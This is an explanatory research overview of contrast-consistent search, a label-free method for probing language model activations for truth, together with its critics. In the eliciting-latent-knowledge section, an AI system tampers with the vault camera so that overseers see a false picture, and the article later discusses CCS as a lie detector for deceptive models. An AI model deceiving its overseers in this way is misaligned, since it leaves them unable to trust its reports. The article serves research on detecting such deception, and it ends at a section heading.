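# Finding what language models know without labels: contrast-consistent search and its critics

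## How contrast-consistent search works, and the case its authors made

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) reads answers to yes-no questions from a language model's internal workings, without any correct answers to learn from. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) and tested it on six models. They presented it as a first step towards finding out what a model knows, as distinct from what it outputs.

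A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation or hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a review is favourable. To build an ordinary probe for truth, a researcher collects statements, has people label each one true or false, and trains the classifier on those labels. This method depends on people's judgment, so the probe learns any mistaken belief they share and cannot be trained on statements they are unable to judge. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels, so, as Schouten and Bloem (2025) note in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, it does not assume that the model's truth-values agree with those of human annotators.

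Burns and colleagues wanted such a method because a model's output may not reflect the information it holds. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot trained to earn high ratings from people may produce errors that the raters cannot catch. Making the model bigger would not fix this, because the problem comes from the training objective.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

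The larger problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with an AI system that runs a vault holding a diamond and full of sensors and actuators. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out sequences whose forecast video looks good to people. In some of those sequences, the diamond is gone and the camera shows a false picture. The predictor must in some form represent the tampering to forecast that picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train an added component, the reporter, to disclose it.

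Training the reporter on easy cases that people can label does not ensure that it will answer hard ones correctly, because two different kinds of reporter would pass that training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match on every case that people judge correctly but differ in the case of the tampered camera. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator.

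Christiano and colleagues want a solution that holds in the worst case, because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, before anyone could develop another. They test proposals through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker tries to describe a coherent scenario where it fails. One such scenario is enough to defeat the method. Burns and colleagues share the goal but treat it as an empirical problem that researchers can make progress on with existing models. Theoretical counterexamples, such as critics' proofs that features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss, therefore do less damage to CCS than they would to a proposed solution to ELK.

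### The algorithm

If "yes" is the right answer to a clear question, "no" is the wrong one, so the probabilities of the two should sum to one. Burns and colleagues supposed that few features inside a language model meet this condition across many questions, and they built CCS to search for one that does.

The search starts from contrast pairs. A researcher writes out each question twice, once with each answer, to get two texts, x+ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and x− ("Are cats mammals? No"). Any task with two mutually exclusive answers can be written this way. For a film review, the endings are "positive" and "negative". For a news article, the prompt lists the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one in random order, and the endings are "choice 1" and "choice 2". The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations, φ(x+) and φ(x−), normally at the last token of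 the last layer.

These activations differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one of the texts is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is of interest, so CCS tries to remove the other by normalisation. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts from each "No" text:

φ̃(x+) = φ(x+) − μ+ and φ̃(x−) = φ(x−) − μ−

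After normalisation, the two groups have the same average, so a probe can no longer separate them by a constant offset. But normalisation removes only the average effect of the answer word. If "Yes" shifts the activations one way on some questions and another way on others, that variation remains.

Next comes the probe, which turns a normalised activation into a probability that the text is true:

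p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a vector with one weight for each number in the activation, b is a single number, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights θ define a direction in activation space, and the probability rises as the activation moves in that direction. The method fits θ and b without changing the language model.

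With labels, one would now choose θ and b to match them. CCS instead chooses the values that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all contrast pairs. The consistency loss penalises probabilities that do not sum to one:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

The confidence loss penalises hedging:

min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The consistency loss and the confidence loss each have a trivial solution on their own. A probe that gives 0.5 to every text has no consistency loss, but it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. A probe that gives 0 to every text has no confidence loss, since the smaller of the two probabilities is always 0, but it rates both "yes" and "no" as certainly wrong. The sum of the losses rules out both probes.

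| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum | Averaged prediction for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the probe assigns 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. Their sum is 0.1 more than one, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the loss, and the smaller probability adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that assigned 0.5 to every text would have a loss of 0.5² = 0.25, five times as large. CCS averages the two estimates that the answer is "yes", 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, to get 0.85.

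The confidence loss does more than rule out the solution that assigns every statement a probability of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem used a later, symmetric version of the loss in experiments on the model Llama-2-7b. When they removed it and blocked the all-0.5 solution by other means, accuracy on a dataset of statements about cities still fell from 99% to 67%.

Training begins from a random direction and lowers the loss in small steps. Burns and colleagues did this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. The starting point can affect accuracy, as Schouten and Bloem found using 30 random starts for each dataset. On the easiest datasets nearly every start gave the same accuracy, but on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the answer token averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. In *Linear representations in language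 models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs on the newer model Gemma 3 reached 90% accuracy on generic factual questions.

The last two rows of the table give opposite answers but have the same loss of zero. CCS therefore cannot distinguish a probe that classifies every statement correctly from one that gets every statement wrong, so it sorts questions into two groups without establishing which is the "yes" group. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and reported the better one. This is a single binary choice per test set, but it does use labels, and it means that CCS can never score below 50%. Even a random probe will on average score slightly above chance under this rule. Burns and colleagues also described a way to choose without labels. If two statements, A and B, fall into opposite groups, one is true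 and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The groups in which the model's activations place these compounds then show which group is the true one. They presented this as possible in principle, provided that the model can handle conjunctions.

### What the 2022 experiments found

The six models were RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, all small and old by present standards. The ten datasets covered sentiment, news and encyclopaedia topics, entailment between sentences, story endings, factual questions and physical common sense. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They used about nine wordings of the prompt per dataset.

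They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model a question and takes the answer it rates more probable. Models often favour one answer word whatever the question, so the stronger baseline, calibrated zero-shot, shifts the threshold until half the predictions go each way. They also trained an ordinary probe on the same activations with correct labels and treated its accuracy as a ceiling. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

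| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Supervised ceiling | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot, and its accuracy varied about half as much across prompt wordings. At the time, it was surprising that unlabelled activations could compete with a model's own answers at all. Still, the margin was modest, closing about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the ceiling. The ceiling is a slightly unfair target, since labels also teach a probe what the task is asking for. Most of the gain came from T5, and without it the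 average advantage falls below two points. A simpler method that uses PCA on contrast pairs, with no consistency loss, averaged 70.1%.

GPT-J is the only one of the six models with the decoder-only design of the GPT models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. On GPT-J, CCS reached 61.7%, better than zero-shot but more than 16 points below the ceiling. Burns acknowledged that the method seemed less consistent on decoder-only models, and he did not know why.

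A probe could score well by picking up a quirk of one dataset, such as which answer word is more often correct. Burns and colleagues checked this by training CCS on each dataset and testing it on every other. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same data. It is hard to attribute this to a quirk of product reviews when the same direction separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and correct answers to factual questions from wrong ones. Transfer was made somewhat easier, however, by taking the normalisation averages from the new dataset. These transfer results also cannot show whether a probe tracks truth or something that correlates with truth on all ten datasets, including what a typical person would say.

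Burns and colleagues also found evidence that CCS does more than recover the answer the model was about to give. For T5 and UnifiedQA, it worked better on the middle layers than on the last layer, which is closest to the output. They also tried a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in blanked-out words. They gave it film-review prompts with no blanks and with the sentiment word in the middle of the text, so the output at the final token should carry little information about sentiment. CCS reached 93.7% on the Amazon data, while a zero-shot method adapted to the same setting reached 71.6%. This is probably their cleanest evidence that a probe can find more in the activations than in the output, though it comes from a single easy dataset.

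### The misleading prefix

The most important case for ELK is a model whose output is false while its activations still encode the right answer. To approximate it, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of questions and absurd answers, such as that life expectancy in the United States was 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then answer the real question wrongly too.

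Prompting the models to give incorrect answers had little effect on most of them, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy even rose by three points. Only UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell sharply, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The abstract's claim about such prompts is based on this result.

A footnote considerably weakens this evidence. When Burns and colleagues filled the prefix with correct answers, the models behaved in much the same way, so the drop in accuracy may come from the odd input rather than from imitating false answers. They also found that, on film reviews, the prefix made UnifiedQA give higher probability to irrelevant words, many of them numbers. They took this as some sign that the model was copying its context, but it looks at least as much like confusion, which is different from giving a false answer while knowing the true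 one.

The result also depends on which part of the model is probed. The stable figures come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. On activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop close to the zero-shot one. Burns and colleagues plausibly interpret this as a sign that earlier stages of processing depend less on what the model is about to output. Anyone using CCS on an unreliable model would therefore have to know which layers to trust.

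They acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on lying models and knew of no existing setup in which models actively deceive. They proposed that future work use CCS as a lie detector once one existed, perhaps on agents that play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards deceit. They also noted a more basic limitation, which is that CCS can succeed only if some direction in the activations separates true inputs from false ones. This requires the model to be able to judge whether an input is true and to actually do so as it reads, and nobody could say precisely when those conditions hold.

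### Burns's case for future models

Burns hoped for more from the approach than these experiments could support, and he argued for it separately. If a future model predicted text so well that its picture of the world was better than any person's, human feedback would fail, because people cannot grade answers they do not understand. An unsupervised method does not use human grades, so questions beyond human ability need not be different in kind from ordinary ones for it. Its success on questions people can check is then some evidence of how it will do on questions they cannot.

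But a model trained on human writing will also represent what a human would say. Someone who believes a statement disbelieves its negation, so this feature satisfies the consistency loss just as truth does. This is the same problem as the human simulator. Burns conceded the point and guessed that the models of 2022 represented only what a human would say.

Burns answered that such truth-like features should be few. Representing whether a claim is true, and whether people would think it true, helps a model predict text, but representing whether Bill Gates in particular would think so seldom does. Researchers could therefore find one truth-like feature with CCS, search for another that has a low loss but little correlation with the first, and continue until they found no more. Burns expected to need only one to three further bits of information, or yes-no choices, to pick the model's own belief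 from the resulting list, and even a list of 1,024 candidates would require only ten.

He thought those choices might not need labels either. On a question that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should be near 50/50, while a feature for the belief of a more knowledgeable model should be confident. A feature for what a deceptive AI would say is harder to exclude, and he had only a rough sketch of how to do it. He estimated a chance of about 75 to 80% that future models will represent truth in a usable way, either by default or after some easy change to their prompts or training.

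The argument depends heavily on the number of candidates, which can grow exponentially with the number of facts. If a model stored each of d facts on its own axis, at +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation, any list of d plus and minus signs would define a direction that gives every statement and its negation opposite values. There are 2^d such lists, and choosing the right one takes d bits, which amounts to a label for every fact. Real models are unlikely to store facts this neatly, but a model might well store them in groups, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects, and each way of recombining the groups would add a candidate.

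The usefulness of CCS also depends on how simply a model encodes truth. If the model uses a single clean direction, an ordinary probe trained on easy labelled questions has a good chance of finding it too, and the lack of labels in CCS is mainly useful as a check on the result. If the encoding is complicated, a linear search will miss it with or without labels. Burns agreed that the 2022 experiments could not show which is the case for models that know more than people do.

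Burns had expected that further unsupervised constraints would improve on CCS, and he later co-wrote a paper that uses a different one, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). In it, Wen, Ankner and colleagues search for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. They use logical consistency mainly to exclude trivial solutions, such as giving every example the same label, and then fine-tune the model on the labels they find. They describe the earlier work as studying "simple toy settings", and report that their method matched the accuracy of training on correct labels on tests of truthfulness and grade-school mathematics. They also built a task they expected the method to fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels to convey that preference, the method did no better than random guessing.

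## How much of the result comes from the consistency loss

If CCS works because few features other than truth are logically consistent, its accuracy is some evidence that it has found truth. But the accuracy may come mostly from the contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair differ only in the answer at the end, so their activations are much the same. If the remaining difference depends mainly on which text is true, almost any way of sorting the differences will recover the answers, and logical consistency explains little of the accuracy.

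### Sorting contrast pairs without the loss

The simplest way to test this is PCA on contrast pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard technique for finding the direction along which a set of points varies most. For each question, the researcher subtracts one normalised activation from the other:

c = φ̃(x+) − φ̃(x−)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share, such as the topic and wording of the question. Suppose that the activation of a true text differs from that of a false one by a fixed vector t, and that half the right answers are "yes". Then c is roughly +t when the answer is "yes" and −t when it is "no". If t is large compared with the noise, the points vary most along t, so PCA finds that direction, and the sign of each question's projection onto it gives the answer. As with CCS, someone has to decide which sign means "yes".

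Burns and colleagues reported this comparison themselves. They also tried a bimodal search, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters that are tight relative to the overall spread. Neither method uses the CCS loss. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the mean again excludes T0.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
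|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |

CCS leads PCA by 1.1 points on average, and Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at up to about 0.8 points. The only large gap is on T0, where PCA does 12 points worse, but the bimodal search beats CCS there, so PCA's lack of a consistency loss can't explain the gap. Burns and colleagues took the similar scores as a sign that truth is a salient feature that is easy to find. They also found that CCS could sometimes do well after training on a single contrast pair, though the results varied a lot between datasets. A probe has thousands of weights, so countless directions would give the two texts in a single pair probabilities near 1 and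 0. When a probe trained on one pair works, the consistency loss can therefore have done little to single out its direction.

In May 2023 Scott Emmons argued from the published figures that the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's accuracy. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper whose experiments largely support his argument, reports his estimate that PCA reaches roughly 97 to 98% of CCS's accuracy. That ratio slightly overstates how close PCA comes, because guessing already gets half the answers right. Counting only accuracy above 50%, PCA achieves about 95% of what CCS does.

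CCS and PCA even classify questions by the same rule, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, pointed out. The averaged prediction of CCS is above 0.5 exactly when p(x+) is greater than p(x−). Since the sigmoid always increases and both probabilities use the same b, this reduces to

θ·(φ̃(x+) − φ̃(x−)) > 0

PCA applies this rule too, with a different θ. The CCS loss therefore matters only through the direction it selects.

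Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether CCS and PCA give the same answers. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Some extra agreement is expected, since both methods use the same activations and a question that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. Their comparison across the layers of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, gives stronger evidence. PCA and k-means, which divides the differences into two groups around two centres, did as well as CCS or better. However, Farquhar and colleagues averaged CCS over all its random starts, while Burns and colleagues kept the start with the lowest loss.

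Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely, which is too strong. Write u for the position of a "Yes" text along some direction and v for that of its "No" partner. Normalisation makes both average to zero, so the variance of their difference, which PCA maximises, is

E[(u − v)²] = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv]

PCA on the differences within contrast pairs finds the direction along which those differences vary most. If the two halves of a pair project to a and b, the pair contributes (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab to the variance. The squares are large when the texts lie far from zero, much as the confidence loss favours probabilities away from the middle. The product term raises the variance when the halves lie on opposite sides of zero, which is a rough form of consistency. For example, a pair at +1 and −1 contributes 4, while a pair at +1 and +1 contributes nothing.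 The success of PCA therefore shows that the particular CCS formula is dispensable, but not that consistency is irrelevant, because taking differences within contrast pairs already builds some of it in.

Fry and colleagues made this trade-off explicit with a loss that rewards distance between the halves of a pair and penalises a midpoint far from zero. Across five datasets it averaged 75.6%, against 73.1% for PCA and 71.1% for CCS, although they used labels to choose the balance between the two terms. They concluded that the pairs drive the success of CCS and that the specific loss is not essential. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package for this kind of research that now uses a descendant of PCA by default. This method rewards high variance and adds explicit terms for negative correlation within pairs and for stability across paraphrases.

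### Roger's experiments and Burns's replies

Two months before Emmons's argument, Fabien Roger examined what CCS finds when it works. For *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), he ran UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, with ten random seeds per experiment. One result in the method's favour was that a single CCS probe trained on all of a model's datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS finds something the datasets share.

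He then scored CCS's random starting directions without training them. Their accuracy averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Keeping the better of the two readings explains little of this, since it would raise random guessing only to about 52% on 400 test questions. The rest must come from the activations. If the activations for true and false texts are far enough apart, even a random direction will usually separate many of them.

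Burns agreed that future work should use this baseline, but he disputed Roger's description of the margin over it as modest, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets. Later figures from Fry and colleagues only partly support him. Their random probes averaged 63.9% accuracy, ranging from 56.0% on GPT-Neo to 72.9% on DeBERTa. But CCS averaged 71.1% on the same data, so training removed only about a fifth of the errors, and on GPT-Neo CCS did slightly worse than the random probes.

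Roger next asked whether the CCS direction is unique. He trained a probe, then trained another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and continued this way for 20 rounds. He credited the idea to Nora Belrose. When he trained on all datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Burns had hoped that a few yes-no choices would be enough to pick out a model's beliefs from the truth-like features. Roger answered that combinations of these directions often work too. If each of the 20 directions can be included or left out, there are 2^20 combinations, about a million, and picking one takes 20 yes-no choices.

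Burns replied that he cared about how many of the directions are functionally different. Many planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, and all of them may produce the same split into true and false. Roger himself gave a simple example in the discussion that followed. If every true text is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false text is at (−1, −1, …, −1), each axis classifies the texts perfectly and is orthogonal to all the others, yet they all give identical answers.

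Roger's experiment did not compare the probes' answers, but the probes' accuracy limits how often they can disagree. Two probes disagree on a yes-no question only when one of them is wrong, so probes with error rates of 8% and 9% can disagree on at most 17% of the test questions. Burns is therefore largely right about these datasets. The limit does not apply to questions that people cannot answer, which are the ones he wanted the method for. Probes that agreed on every easy question could still disagree on those.

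In a further experiment, Roger used labels to find the difference-of-means direction, which runs from the average activation of false texts to that of true ones, and removed it from the activations. Both CCS and a supervised probe then fell to about 50% accuracy, so this one direction held all the information about truth that a linear probe could use. CCS had not found it, since removing the CCS direction lowered accuracy by only about a point. Roger concluded that CCS is a poor tool for experiments that try to delete a model's information about truth. Burns agreed but found the result encouraging, because it suggested to him that there is just one truth-like feature. He proposed using the difference between the averages of the two groups that CCS produces as an improved direction.

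His inference is weak, however, because accuracy would usually be expected to drop to chance whether the activations contain one truth-like feature or several. One reader built artificial data with two independent dimensions that each predicted the label, removed the difference of means, and found that no linear classifier worked afterwards. Roger agreed that the effect is not specific to neural networks, though it does not hold for every dataset.

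### Accurate probes with a high loss

The result that bears most directly on the consistency loss concerns how well the trained probes satisfy it on new questions. For comparison, Roger worked out the best score available to a probe that ignores its input and always outputs the same probability p. Its loss is

p² + (2p − 1)² = 5p² − 4p + 1

which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. (The best constant is below 0.5 because the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 and not outputs near 1, and Burns agreed elsewhere that this loss was not quite what he wanted.) On test questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2.

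Probes with a high loss could still be accurate, because the answer depends only on which of the two probabilities is higher. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to a true "Yes" text and 0.75 to the false "No" text. It rates both answers as probably true, so its loss is 0.49 + 0.56 = 1.05, about five times that of the constant probe. Yet its averaged prediction for "yes" is 0.6, which is correct. Roger found that probes often made such contradictory judgments on new questions, and he recommended more training data or stronger regularisation, which discourages extreme weights. The original paper's histogram showed confident, consistent predictions, but they came from training data, and Burns conceded that the paper should have said so.

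Burns did not think the test loss mattered much. He regarded CCS as a way of finding accurate clusters, and since it needs no labels, a researcher can include the questions that need answering in the training data. This is a reasonable defence of CCS as a classifier, but it gives up much of the original argument for trusting CCS, which was based on consistency. If a probe's answers to new questions are accurate but inconsistent, their accuracy is not evidence that the probe has found a consistent feature.

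CCS normally reads activations at the answer. In his last experiment, Roger added text after it. A full stop made no difference, but on GPT-J a phrase such as "That's right!" sometimes made last-layer CCS probes much worse. Probes eight layers earlier were less affected, and those on UnifiedQA did not get worse. Roger suggested that the last layer of a model like GPT-J keeps mainly the information used to predict the next token. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a supervised probe on the same last-layer activations did as well as before. A linear probe could still use the information, but minimising the CCS loss did not find such a probe.

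Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, also studied why CCS does poorly on such next-token models and improved its performance on them. They used conjunctions to remove the remaining need for labels, and added baselines that take a model's answer from an intermediate layer, to clarify where CCS adds value.

The contrast pairs account for most of the accuracy in the 2022 experiments, and the CCS loss is one of several workable ways to choose a direction from them. This weakens the argument that the probes track truth because their answers are consistent, but it does not show that they track something else. Subtracting one half of a pair from the other removes what the texts have in common but leaves every property that depends on which answer was given. Those properties include whether the answer is true and whether most people would accept it, so replacing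 CCS with PCA does not help to tell the two apart.

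## The DeepMind critique: the method finds the most prominent feature

In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind argued that CCS and similar methods find the most prominent feature, the one that most strongly separates the activations, whether or not it is truth. The team had wanted to build a deception detector that compared a model's knowledge with its claims, and spent a long time trying to make CCS good enough for this before losing confidence in it. They proved two theorems about the CCS loss, then planted rival features in the text to test whether the probes would find those instead.

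### Two theorems about the loss

Theorem 1 covers any yes-no feature of the questions. Call it h, and let it assign each question a 1 or a 0. It could be the right answer, or just the result of a coin toss. Now take a probe that outputs

p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h

These always sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss, which squares the smaller of the two, is also zero. The averaged prediction is [h + 1 − (1 − h)]/2 = h, so the probe answers every question exactly as h does. In this example, h comes from a coin toss:

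| Question | Right answer | h | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the Moon a planet? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is seven a prime number? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than guessing, yet its loss is as low as that of a perfect probe. There are 2^4 = 16 ways to assign 1s and 0s to four questions, and each of them has a probe with zero loss. (A real CCS probe ends in a sigmoid, which never quite reaches 0 or 1, so its loss can approach zero without getting there.)

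Theorem 2 extends this to probes whose loss is not zero. For any probe and any target classification g, there is a new probe that has the same loss and classifies every question as g does. The new probe keeps the original's two probabilities where the original's answer matches g, and replaces each probability p with 1 − p where it does not.

That is true only if the loss treats 0 and 1 alike, which the original confidence loss does not. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a symmetric version:

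min{p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−)}²

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. Flipping both probabilities gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the averaged prediction for "yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The consistency loss stays at 0.01, because the two probabilities should sum to 1 and they sum to 1.1 before the flip and 0.9 after it. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, but the symmetric version stays at 0.01. So a low loss does not by itself show which classification a probe has found.

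Both theorems are about probes in general, whereas CCS uses linear ones. The text contains no information about a coin toss, so no linear probe could predict the result on new questions, even if it fit a small training set. Even if a linear probe could represent an unwanted feature, training might not find that probe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They think the outcome depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that make training favour one solution over another, which vary with the prompt, the optimiser and the model.

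The theorems refute the idea that the loss picks out knowledge by its form. But they cover every possible classification, including those the model does not represent, so Burns's guess that few features inside a real model achieve a low loss still has to be tested empirically.

### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues used three of the original datasets: film reviews (IMDb), yes-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and encyclopaedia topics (DBpedia). They tested T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a larger decoder-only model. They trained each method with 50 random seeds and reported the results from every seed.

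In the first experiment, the DeepMind researchers added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without these words, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they were added. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did a substantial number of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe could still classify the reviews, so the model's activations still contained the information needed to do so.

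The results varied by model and dataset. In Chinchilla on DBpedia, the correct topic remained more prominent than the added word. PCA and k-means still found the topic, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added word, although some of its CCS probes also learned it. When different seeds produced different probes, Burns's rule of keeping the run with the lowest loss might have selected either kind.

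Real datasets don't have random fruit names at the end of their questions, but they may well contain patterns nobody has noticed, such as whether a question begins with "What" or "Why". The experiment shows that the method can find such a pattern instead of the intended feature, even when the pattern is unrelated to the answer.

### How a linear probe can find the added word

At first sight the result looks impossible. Since both texts in a pair end in the same word, a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high consistency loss. The probe must do what Theorem 1 describes and reverse its output when the answer word changes:

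| Ending of the text | Probe output |
|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | High |
| "negative. Banana" | Low |
| "positive. Shed" | Low |
| "negative. Shed" | High |

This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which a linear probe can't build from the two words separately. Suppose "positive" adds a to the probe's score, "Banana" adds b, and every text starts at c. The two texts that should score high get a + b + c and c, and the two that should score low get a + c and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + 2c, so the first two can't both score higher than the other two. The probe can work only if the activations also have a direction for the combination itself. Normalisation leaves that direction in place because its values are high for half of the "positive" texts and low for the other half, so they average out to zero.

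Sam Marks thought it absurd that a model would encode such a useless combination, and he set out to disprove it. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), he put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, half of which contained "not". But a linear probe on Llama-2-13B could read the combination of the name and the "not" almost perfectly. He got similar results with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". When he shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than 75% on the name and the "not". A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, because this gives the right answer in three of the four cases. This suggests that the model learned the combination in training, and that the probe's success is not just a result of having so many dimensions.

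The combined feature may not be present in every model, however. In the discussion of Marks's post, another researcher tested a different model on a combination of the names and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for the separate features scored over 90%, but the best probe for the combination reached only 75%.

Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind authors, argued there that combinations of features usually stand out less than the individual features. He also pointed out that truth in a contrast pair is such a combination, because whether "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true depends on both the question and the answer word. Normalisation and the comparison within each pair remove most of the simpler features, so the remaining alternatives to truth are mainly other combinations.

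### Alice's opinions

For a more realistic distraction, Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompt. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copied, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. A plot of the activations showed two main groups, one for each opinion, with smaller groups inside them for the sentiment.

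One statement of Alice's opinion was enough to produce a clear effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, such as "She says it's clearly positive", and even then CCS followed Alice only on some seeds. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training made this model more robust.

Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probe may detect only whether two words match, rather than what Alice believes. If Alice thinks the review is "positive", the text ending in "positive" repeats her word and the other text does not. A probe that detected only this match would give the same results without representing a character. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that CCS finds the beliefs of simulated characters, though it is still good evidence that a prominent distraction can replace the intended feature.

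The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the question being tested. It uses texts from DBpedia, half of them about companies. In the worked examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. A new text follows, with a request for her answer. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies but did well on every other topic. PCA and k-means mostly remained correct, although the activations split more clearly into companies and other topics.

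The effect did not appear in the other two models. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate throughout, and T5-11B's had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else, whether or not the prompt mentioned Alice's politics. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) did not reproduce the result on three more models, where ordinary CCS had high accuracy. The DeepMind team also built a dataset of claims on which certain political stances are associated with mistaken beliefs, to test whether CCS would report those beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. The best evidence for the simulated-character interpretation therefore comes from about half the seeds of one model.

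### The professor prompt

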